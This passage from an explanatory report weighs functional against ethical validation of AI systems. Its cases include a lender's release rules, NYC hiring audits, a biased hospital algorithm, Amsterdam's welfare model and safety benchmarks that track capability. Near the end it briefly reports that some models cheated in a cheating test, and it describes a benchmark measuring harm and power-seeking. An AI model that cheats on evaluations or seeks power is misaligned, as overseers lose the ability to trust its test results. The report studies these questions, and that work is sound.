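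Chan also recommends monitoring after release, which avoids part of the problem because the conversations are real. The lender could ask reviewers to grade a random sample of them by the criteria it used before release, then compare the failure rates. But the reviewers would be reading about customers' debts and illnesses, so the lender would need a proper basis for using those messages, as it did for training.

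## How test results decide whether a system is released

The lender's managers now have a test report for the loan model. It lists an accuracy of 84.2%, a gap of 0.10 between two groups' true positive rates, and some doubts about the explanations. To decide whether to release the model, the managers need a rule about which results allow a release and somebody with the authority to refuse one.

### From the test report to a signature

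CSIRO's *RAI Acceptance Testing* describes a form of ethical acceptance testing, which Lu and colleagues also recommend. (CSIRO is Australia's national science agency, and RAI stands for responsible AI.) The method uses "user stories", a software development term for short statements of what somebody needs. An ethical user story for the lender might be "As a refused applicant, I want to know which change would have got me the loan." The customer can write the acceptance test for this story before the developers start work, and the test then serves as a contract between them.

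As evidence, CSIRO wants a test result for each ethical requirement and a history of who fixed which problem. It acknowledges that the tests may need frequent updates and can't cover every ethical concern. The procedure also doesn't specify who can stop a release. The lender could divide the work like this:

| Job | Who could do it | What they put on file |
|---|---|---|
| Set the criteria and thresholds | The head of lending, after talking to borrowers and debt advisers | The criteria, dated before the tests |
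| Run the tests | Testers from outside the team that built the model | The model version, the data and every result, including failed runs |
| Decide | A senior manager whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch | The decision, the reasons and any conditions |
| Watch the model in use | A testing leader for each principle | Complaints, sampled decisions and later tests |

If the model fails, the manager can send it back for repair, abandon it, or allow a narrower use that avoids the fault. For example, the lender could let the model approve applications by itself but have a clerk review every refusal. The clerk may be biased too, so the lender would have to test the model and the clerk together.

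The manager may also want to release a failed model because the process it would replace is worse. This can be a good reason, but the manager should have to write it down, sign it and set a date when the permission expires.

### Blocking rules and combined scores

Under a blocking rule, the firm releases a system only if it passes every check. Under a combined rule, the firm adds the results into one score and releases the system if the total is high enough.

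Suppose the lender measures accuracy $A$ as a percentage, and fairness $F$ as the lower group's true positive rate divided by the higher group's, also as a percentage. The blocking rule requires both to be at least 80. The combined rule requires

$$0.7A + 0.3F \ge 80$$

A developer now offers a new model, and the lender tests it on the same 1,000 borrowers:

| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
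| Good borrowers approved in group A | 378 of 420 | 420 of 420 |
| Good borrowers approved in group B | 160 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Defaulters approved | 76 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Fairness | 88.9 | 70.0 |
| Combined score | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| Blocking rule | pass | fail |

The new model makes only 60 mistakes, but all of them are refusals of good borrowers in group B. It still gets the higher combined score because, with these weights, each extra point of accuracy offsets a loss of $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3, points of fairness. The new model gains 9.8 points of accuracy, enough to offset a loss of almost 23 points of fairness, and it loses only 19.

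Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If accuracy and fairness count equally, the new model's score drops to 82, which is below the current model's score but still a pass. The extra accuracy also mostly benefits different people from those it harms. The lender avoids 76 bad loans, while 20 more good borrowers in group B are denied loans.

Blocking release whenever a system fails a check has drawbacks. Suppose a lender runs ten independent checks, and each has a 5% chance of failing a good system because of an unlucky sample. The chance that a good system fails at least one is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The rule also blocks a system that barely fails a check just as it blocks one that fails badly. If the lender requires several fairness criteria that conflict, no realistic model may pass.

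These are reasons to have few blocking checks and large samples, but not good reasons to let accuracy compensate for unfairness. A combined score is more useful for choosing between systems that have already met every minimum, because any of them would be acceptable.

### When to test again

A signature covers the version that the testers examined, in the use they had in mind. Several kinds of change can make the old results unreliable:

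| Change | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New data | The developer retrains the model on last year's loans | Repeat all the tests |
| New version | A supplier updates the language model behind the chatbot | Repeat all the tests |
| New instructions | An employee edits the chatbot's system prompt | Repeat the tests of the chatbot's answers |
| New use | The lender moves from car loans to mortgages | Review the criteria, then repeat the tests |
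| New circumstances | A recession changes who can repay | Compare recent decisions with the original results |

The last change is easy to miss because the firm has not changed the model itself. CSIRO therefore connects monitoring to the original tests. If bias appears while the system is in use, the monitoring report goes back to the leader of bias testing.

Repeated testing can also let a bad model pass. Suppose a model that should fail has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes five trivial changes and tests each version on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. Reusing the same sample is no safer, because the developer can adjust the model to fit those borrowers. The lender should count every attempt and confirm any pass that follows earlier failures on a larger sample that the developer has never seen.

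### What the person who signs should see

A manager who sees only the final scores can't tell how the team got them. *capAI*, a procedure published in March 2022, deals with this by following a system through design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. It has three outputs:

- An internal review protocol documents how the organisation prevents, responds to and corrects failures. It is confidential, although the organisation may have to disclose it in a legal dispute.
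- A summary datasheet describes the system's purpose, functions and performance for the EU's public database.
- An external scorecard summarises the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and others. Publishing it is optional.

*capAI* also requires the organisation to state explicitly any trade-off it has to make between its aims. The lender, for instance, would have to write down that it rejected the more accurate model because of its effect on group B. This makes it harder to claim later that nobody noticed the conflict. The weak point is the scorecard, which a firm produces from its own confidential review and which readers may be unable to check. The procedure was also written for a draft of the EU's AI Act, so a firm using it now has to compare it with the final law.

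A file can contain plenty of evidence without making clear what the evidence is supposed to prove. Burr and Leslie (2022), in *Ethical assurance*, adapt a method from safety engineering to address this. Makers of aircraft parts, for example, may write an assurance case, a structured argument that a part is acceptably safe in a particular role. Burr and Leslie extend the method to goals such as fairness and explainability. A case for the loan model might look like this:

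- Main claim: the model is fair enough to screen applications for car loans.
  - Supporting claim: good borrowers have similar chances of approval in every group. The evidence is the true positive rates, with their confidence intervals.
  - Supporting claim: the lender tested the groups most at risk of unfair refusals. The evidence is past complaints and interviews with applicants.
  - Supporting claim: true positive rates are the right thing to compare. The evidence is the lender's written reasons and the objections it received from borrowers and debt advisers.

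A critic can now challenge a particular step. The original test's interval for the gap was about 0.04 to 0.16, so the first supporting claim is weak. The last claim needs an argument about values, and a larger sample wouldn't help it.

Burr and Leslie want affected people to help build the case, partly to prevent "ethics washing". They also complain that audits and documentation often come too late to influence how a team works. Both points are sensible, but the developer still writes the case and could write a persuasive one for a bad system. Before signing, the manager could reduce this risk by asking someone else to look for the weakest claim.

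### Singapore's outside testers

Singapore has tried having outside firms test AI systems. Its voluntary AI testing programme, AI Verify, has a non-profit foundation that belongs to IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that began in February 2025 and matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

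The pilot required participants to test an application that was live or about to go live, and the tester had to come from a different organisation than the builder or user. The pilot focused on technical tests, so a firm couldn't meet the pilot's aims by showing that it had followed a good process. AI Verify Foundation wanted to test whole applications because connecting a language model to a company's data and software creates new points of failure. The acceptable error rate also depends on the use. For example, a hospital may tolerate far fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk.

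EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This is consistent with evidence that judge models can be accurate overall and still score a particular criterion wrongly.

The pilot contributed to a voluntary starter kit. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit's first version covers invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and attacks on the system. If the chatbot passed those tests, the lender would still have much of its ethical validation to do, including finding out whether customers had agreed to the use of their messages and whether the chatbot's explanations were true.

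In October 2026, Singapore added a kit that checks which tools an AI agent used, which data it accessed and what decisions it made, as Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. The government also announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accreditation could help a buyer find a competent tester, but the buyer still has to ask which criteria the tester used.

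### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest testing duties on "high-risk" systems. The lender's model would be one of these, because Annex III of the Act includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, list the duties for such systems, which include both functional and ethical ones:

| Duty | Kind of validation | What it means for the loan model |
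|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Functional | It predicts repayment well enough for its purpose, and the instructions state how accurate it is |
| Robustness and cybersecurity | Functional | It copes with errors in applications and resists attacks |
| Data governance | Largely ethical | The developer looks for biases in the data that could lead to discrimination, and acts on them |
| Transparency | Ethical | The organisation using the model can interpret its scores and knows its limits |
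| Human oversight | Ethical | A person can understand, override or stop it |

Risk management and documentation support both ethical and functional validation. The transparency duty in the table mainly helps the organisation that uses the system. A separate article gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation.

The Act doesn't allow developers to offset one of these duties against another, so high accuracy doesn't excuse a lack of human oversight. In this respect it works like a blocking rule. It requires developers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, but doesn't set the threshold values. For most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, the developer assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

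These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the dates now in force:

- 2 August 2026: most of the Act's other rules began to apply.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules begin to apply to Annex III systems, such as those for lending and recruitment.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

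One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. By October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly just provided more time. The extra time is still useful if it leads to good standards, since without them the lender has little guidance on how accurate a system must be.

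Firms may also need the time. Lai and colleagues interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners, and found that organisations often had no structured way to trace a legal duty to a requirement and then to evidence. The sample is too small to estimate how common this problem is, but a firm that has it could run good tests and still be unable to show which duty each test addresses.

### New York's bias audits

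New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. Once a year, an independent auditor has to calculate how each tool's results for applicants differ by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The main metric is the "impact ratio". For tools that select candidates, this is the selection-rate ratio used earlier for loans. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer who interviews the top ten will interview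 no women.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the law requires employers to report the ratios but doesn't require the ratios to reach any particular value. Under this law, a tool must have an audit to be released, but an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Few employers seem to have published an audit report. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool has enough influence on the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. Two firms using the same software can reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. *Null Compliance*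 calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the impact ratios that Wright's team collected were above 0.8, an apparently good result. Gerchick's team later examined 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because a single audit may report dozens of ratios.

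Missing data make both figures uncertain. In 83% of the 116 audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If an employer knows that $n$ applicants belong to a group and that $k$ of them were successful, and the group of another $x$ applicants is unknown, then the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

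$$\frac{k}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80. It also assesses 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 are women, the women's rate is between 0.33 and 0.50, depending on how many of the 20 were selected, and the ratio is between 0.67 and 1. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and the share fell to 28% when they instead assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the known ones.

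Some audits had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. The law also allows test data when there are too few real applicants. One auditor generated the scores at random, which can show that the auditor's calculations work but hardly anything about the tool.

The annual repeat was also unreliable. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these seemed to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between reports.

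The city did little to find these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the state comptroller, who called the enforcement ineffective. The responsible city department found one case of non-compliance in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

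The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and that automated decisions are among its priorities.

### Whether it matters who runs the check

Critics suspect that many ethics checks are mainly publicity. *capAI* uses the term "ethics bluewashing" for unsubstantiated claims that make an AI system appear more ethical than it is. A firm could easily create that impression without lying by picking its own criteria, running its own tests and publishing only the good results.

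New York's experience suggests that hiring an outside auditor isn't enough to prevent it. One software vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, but the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor gave "passed" verdicts even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had given a failing verdict. Readers can't tell whether the auditor was too lenient or clients with bad results kept them private.

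Employers have a financial reason to keep bad results private. Wright and colleagues estimate the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 30 find a ratio below 0.8. If 20 of those 30 don't publish and everyone else does, only 10 of the 80 published audits, or 12.5%, will show a low ratio. The public would then underestimate how common low ratios are, even if every published number were correct.

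Independent auditors also need access to the system. Employers usually rent hiring tools, so the vendor holds the model and its training data, and an employer that hires an auditor may be unable to provide either. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur note that the city's rules mostly don't specify how auditors get access, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system, partly because it doesn't define key terms clearly.

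Some auditors have tried to do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds criteria for governance and risk assessment to the required calculations, because a system can have harmful effects that the calculations alone don't detect. The added criteria give an auditor more ways to find faults, but an employer who wants a less demanding audit can hire a different auditor.

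There is better evidence that competent outsiders find faults when they have access. Tramèr and colleagues could disprove another team's privacy guarantee because that team had published its code. The comptroller's staff found many more potential problems than the city department did in the same 32 audits. But the department had not followed its own review workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so the difference may come from the staff's more careful work as well as their independence. Neither case compares internal and external testers under equal conditions.

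Internal checks also have advantages, because employees can see the data, talk to the developers and fix a fault before anyone is harmed. In the best-known study of how this works in a large firm, Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. In such an audit, the auditor assesses whether an organisation's conduct is consistent with ethical principles.

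A firm can have its own staff test early and often, and hire an outsider to run the tests that decide release. The outsider should choose the sample, have access to the model and receive the same fee whatever the result. The firm could also announce the audit before it begins and commit to publishing the outcome, so that customers would notice if the report never appeared.

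## Whether the two checks can be kept separate

The lender's managers received separate results on whether the loan model works and whether it is fair. Reporting them separately makes sense only if people can answer one question without first answering the other. This is difficult, as an American hospital and the city of Amsterdam both found when they used AI systems on real people.

### The hospital score that predicted cost

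American health systems use software to pick patients for extra-care programmes, and much of it uses cost as a stand-in for need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product, using data on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital. The software calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

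The software predicted the following year's costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care that year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

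Because Black patients received less care, their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of their costs therefore underestimated their needs.

If this system's job was to find the sickest patients, it failed both functional and ethical validation, because it overlooked people who were sicker than those it chose. It passed functional validation and failed only ethical validation if its job was to find expensive patients. The first description better fits the stated goal, which was to identify complex health needs. Yet the industry judged such software by how accurately it predicted costs, as the Society of Actuaries did when it compared ten of the most widely used algorithms.

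### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam wanted a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city aimed to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of the applications it investigated. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so wrongly flagging someone can do real harm.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out sex, nationality and age. The city judged fairness by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones.

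The developers corrected this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to applicants with Western ones. Among applications that had not deserved it, they did the opposite. In tests, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared.

The city was optimistic by then. Its entry in the Dutch government's register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than staff did. In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports describe what happened:

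| | Corrected model before the pilot | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags by nationality | Equally likely for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | More likely for Dutch applicants |
| Wrong flags by sex | The city had not tried to correct a bias against men | 22% more likely for women |
| Finding applications that deserve investigation | 20% more accurate than caseworkers | No better than caseworkers |
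| Number of investigations | Expected to fall | Rose |

The model failed on both performance and bias, and the bias had reversed direction. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

It then went back to relying on caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy about this. His concern was reasonable, since the evidence against the model didn't make the caseworkers any fairer.

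### Reasons to keep them apart

The main advantage of separate verdicts is that a good result on one check can't hide a bad result on the other, as it can in a combined score. In Amsterdam, the project manager, Paul de Koning, took the fairness result after the correction as a reason to go on. But a separate functional criterion made it obvious that a fair model would still miss the city's aim if it was no better than a caseworker.

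Separate verdicts also help developers find the right fix. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversed bias was harder to explain. A single verdict of "fail" would not have distinguished the two problems.

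The checks may also need different evidence and expertise. Insurance claims were enough to test whether the hospital software predicted cost. To find out whether it selected the sickest patients, Obermeyer and colleagues needed diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. An actuary can test the cost predictions, but deciding which readings reflect a need for care takes medical knowledge.

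The argument from evidence doesn't always apply, though. In Amsterdam, the same counts of right and wrong flags supplied both results. For any group,

$$\text{share wrongly flagged} = \text{share flagged} \times \text{share of flags that are wrong}$$

In the first version of the model, the share of applicants wrongly flagged was $0.530 \times 0.333 = 0.177$ for non-Dutch applicants and $0.346 \times 0.396 = 0.137$ for Dutch ones. The share was higher for non-Dutch applicants because the model flagged them much more often, even though those flags were more often right.

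The city wanted to reduce both factors on the right anyway, because its functional aims were fewer investigations and fewer pointless ones. Its functional criteria applied to the overall numbers, and its fairness criterion compared them between groups. The two kinds of criteria were separate, but any change to the threshold affected the results on both.

### When a system doesn't work at all

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji and colleagues complain that researchers and policymakers discuss how to make AI ethical without asking whether it works. They use 283 cases to classify how AI systems fail. Developers build some systems carelessly, organisations use others indiscriminately, and vendors make misleading claims about what their products can do. On this view, a system that doesn't work is already an ethical failure, and people should be able to object to it without waiting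 for a fairness test.

This is a good objection for systems that have power over people. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes welfare recipients, opposed the pilot partly because only around 3% of applications are fraudulent. Suppose a model correctly judges 90% of both honest and fraudulent applications. Out of 1,000 applications, it will flag 27 of the 30 fraudulent ones and 97 of the 970 honest ones. Although the model is 90% accurate, 78% of the people it flags are honest. Whether this is acceptable is an ethical question, but answering it requires the functional results.

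Fairness tests can also make a useless system look good. A hiring tool that gave every applicant a random score would select people from each group at about the same rate, so with enough applicants it would do very well in a New York bias audit. The law doesn't require the auditor to check whether the scores predict job performance.

Functional failure therefore has to count as evidence in the ethical verdict, but the two verdicts can still differ. A music service that recommends dull songs works badly without wronging anyone, and software that secretly tracks an ex-partner may work perfectly. Raji and colleagues themselves want to keep the concept of functionality narrow. They reject defining it as whatever stakeholders expect, because people also expect ethical treatment. The ISO/IEC definition of functional suitability has the same problem, since it refers to users' "implied needs", which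 presumably include fair treatment.

This also answers the earlier objection about the lender that replaced its model with a lottery. The lottery fails ethically if it lends to people whom the debt will ruin. To detect this, the lender should add an ethical criterion, such as a limit on how many borrowers end up with debts they can't repay. Repayment records would then serve as evidence for both checks, and the lottery would fail each for a different reason.

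Some critics would reject certain AI systems before any fairness test. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) builds on Raji and colleagues' argument and focuses on "Impossible AI", which it argues people should refuse instead of trying to reform. It cites Wang and colleagues, who concluded that models that predict individuals' futures to make decisions about them are so flawed in current use that people should presume them illegitimate. Hans de Zwart, who informally advised Amsterdam, raised a similar objection to Smart Check. He thinks a city can't predict its citizens' future behaviour, and he doubted that it has the right to judge that behaviour from data about the past.

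If a task really is impossible, the developer does not need to test whether the system performs it fairly. But a presumption that a task is impossible can be wrong in a particular case, and a developer who wants to overturn it first needs good evidence that the system works.

### Values in the choice of what to measure

Someone has to decide what a system should predict and which mistakes matter before anyone can measure how well it works. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that these decisions depend on ethical values even when they look technical. They discuss machine learning benchmarks, which combine datasets with metrics to compare models, and draw on the long dispute over IQ tests.

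They rely mainly on the "thick concept", which describes and evaluates at the same time. Calling someone open-minded describes how she thinks and also praises her. Health and intelligence are thick concepts too, and so is the "need" that the hospital software was supposed to find. Saying that a patient is in need means that she is ill, but it also implies that she ought to get help.

Replacing the word "intelligence" with a number doesn't remove the problem. Some intelligence researchers prefer to study $g$, a statistical factor that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one mental task to do well on others. But $g$ doesn't define the narrower abilities that interest them, and they still have to choose the tasks and decide what a valid test should predict. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li quote a standard that a test should predict outcomes "that people deem important", which leaves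 open who decides. Once a benchmark becomes popular, the choices behind it can be hard to reverse, because researchers build models that do well on it, and the success of these models makes the benchmark look like the right one.

The hospital data show how much such a choice can matter. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way to predict different outcomes, and looked at the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile:

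| The model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, whether total cost or chronic conditions. Which model is more accurate therefore depends on the outcome chosen, and choosing chronic conditions instead of cost almost doubles the Black share of the selected patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was reasonable, since one aim of the programme was to save money.

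A poor choice of outcome can also mislead developers about which information to use. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic data released by Obermeyer's team. The larger model had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, while the smaller one had 128, all about current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

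Extra information can do harm because it may help to predict the stand-in without helping to predict the real outcome. Let $Y$ be the real outcome (need), $Y'$ the stand-in (cost), $Z$ the extra input (past spending) and $X$ the other inputs. If the model uses $Z$ linearly, leaving it out gives better predictions of need whenever, on average,

$$\text{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X) > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) \le 0$$

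Suppose two patients are equally ill now, but one spent more on care last year because she lives near a good clinic. She will probably spend more next year too, although she is no more likely to be ill. A model that uses past spending will rank her above the other patient for no medical reason.

Measured against need, the smaller model was both more accurate and better for Black patients. A tester who checked only the cost predictions would probably have preferred the larger model, since more inputs usually improve predictions of the outcome a model was trained on. That tester might also have thought that the hospital had to trade some accuracy for fairness. The two checks would have seemed to conflict because cost was a bad criterion for the functional check.

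Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li are therefore right that functional validation isn't free of values. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who criticizes the idea of value-free science but still allows for a limited form of neutrality. In functional validation, values mostly enter when people choose the criterion, and the result is then a matter of fact. A manager who wants to cut costs and a doctor who wants to treat the sickest can agree on every figure in the table while disagreeing about which column matters. So whoever is responsible for ethical validation should review the functional criterion before the tests begin.

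### Principles written as ordinary requirements

An engineer might wonder why ethics needs its own check at all. Software teams already test for speed, security and reliability, and could add fairness to the list. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, go some way towards this. They divide the eight principles in Australia's national AI framework into two groups, much as Lu and colleagues divide theirs:

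| Group | Principles | How to validate them |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to software qualities | Human, social and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy and security; reliability and safety | Measure the quality where possible, as with reliability, or compare the development process with good practice |
| Governance issues | Transparency and explainability; contestability; accountability | Check that the system or the organisation provides what the principle calls for, such as a way to challenge a decision |

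Zhu and colleagues add that developers can sometimes write principles in the first group as functional requirements. The Australian list's principle of reliability and safety calls for systems to operate reliably "in accordance with their intended purpose", which is close to the definition of functional validation. A firm that used this list would therefore be doing functional validation as part of its ethical validation.

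Writing principles as requirements gives developers something to build and testers something to check. But testing a system against its written requirements is only verification. If the lender must answer every challenge to a refusal within five days, it could comply by rejecting every challenge on the fourth day. Somebody still has to ask whether applicants have a real chance of changing the decision.

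Zhu and colleagues give a further reason to expect such gaps. They consider it impossible to specify completely what an AI system should and shouldn't do, because it acts with some autonomy in situations its developers didn't foresee. They therefore recommend continuing to validate systems after release.

In *Artificial Intelligent Ethics in the Digital Era*, García-Cuesta (2020) goes further and rejects the split between "ethical" and "functional". One of the paper's six design principles, "full functionality", is that ethics complements everything else the system does. García-Cuesta adapted this principle from privacy by design, an approach in which engineers build in privacy from the start.

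Yet the system that García-Cuesta sketches has a separate part for checking ethics. A controller lists the actions the system could take. A simulation module adds the ethical rules for the situation and the people involved, and an ethical evaluation module checks the options against these rules before the controller acts. The proposal is short and reports no tests. Its objection is best understood as advice to designers not to assume that they must give up usefulness to gain ethics. A tester can agree with this and still want to know whether a system falls short on ethics or on usefulness.

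### Ethics scores that rise with capability

The remaining challenge is in measurement, because an ethics test might just be another capability test if more capable models automatically score better on it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in AI safety benchmarks, including some for bias and machine ethics. The title is their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

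They first needed one number for each model's general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differ most:

$$\text{capability score of model } i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Here $B$ is the table of scores, with one row per model, and $PC_1$ contains the weights. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

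They next compared the capability scores with each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The result is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

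Two popular tests of "alignment", which in practice measure whether people like a model's answers, came out as follows:

| Benchmark | How it works | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A model grades answers to 80 questions with follow-ups | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | People choose between the answers of two anonymous models | 0.62 | 0.62 |

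For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and scores on the maths sections of two American college entrance exams correlate at 0.82. By this standard, MT-Bench is hard to tell apart from a capability test. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

These two benchmarks are fairly weak evidence about ethics tests in general. People like competent answers, so their preferences are probably related to capability. Scores on a test of whether a model leaks private data or treats two groups equally might have a quite different relationship to capability. Ren and colleagues found high correlations with capability for many safety benchmarks but not all, and they found it hard to predict which correlations would be low. They therefore want developers of new safety benchmarks to report this correlation. They also point out that a low correlation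 doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave random scores would have one too.

It probably matters whether a test measures knowledge or conduct. ETHICS, one of the benchmarks in the study, tests whether models understand moral norms in everyday situations. A model trained on more text will tend to know more about norms, but it may still break them. MACHIAVELLI, another of the benchmarks, instead measures how much harm a model does and how much power it seeks while playing text adventure games.

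Later results are also mixed. One model did best in almost every section of OpenAI's test, which could happen if the scores depended on capability, but two of Google's recent models cheated at very different rates. Neither result is a substitute for Ren and colleagues' method, which someone could apply to the much newer models in Gray Swan's cheating test.

An ethics test would still be necessary even if capability scores and ethics scores were highly correlated. Health costs and health needs are highly correlated for patients in general, which is partly why the hospital software looked sound even though it underestimated the needs of Black patients. Similarly, a capability score could predict most models' ethics scores and be badly wrong about the model the lender wants to buy.

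The correlation does change who deserves credit for a good score. Suppose that chatbot A's capability suggests a score of 70 on an ethics test and chatbot B's suggests 90, but A scores 80 and B scores 88. If the test is sound, the lender should prefer B, because customers benefit from good conduct whatever its cause. But only A's developer has evidence of improving the model's ethics by more than would be expected from its capability.

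### Which kind of separation survives

Doing the two checks at different times is the hardest kind of separation to defend. The hospital software's main ethical fault came from what the developer chose to predict, before there was a model to test. A firm that completes functional validation before it thinks about ethics will discover such a fault late, when it is expensive to fix.

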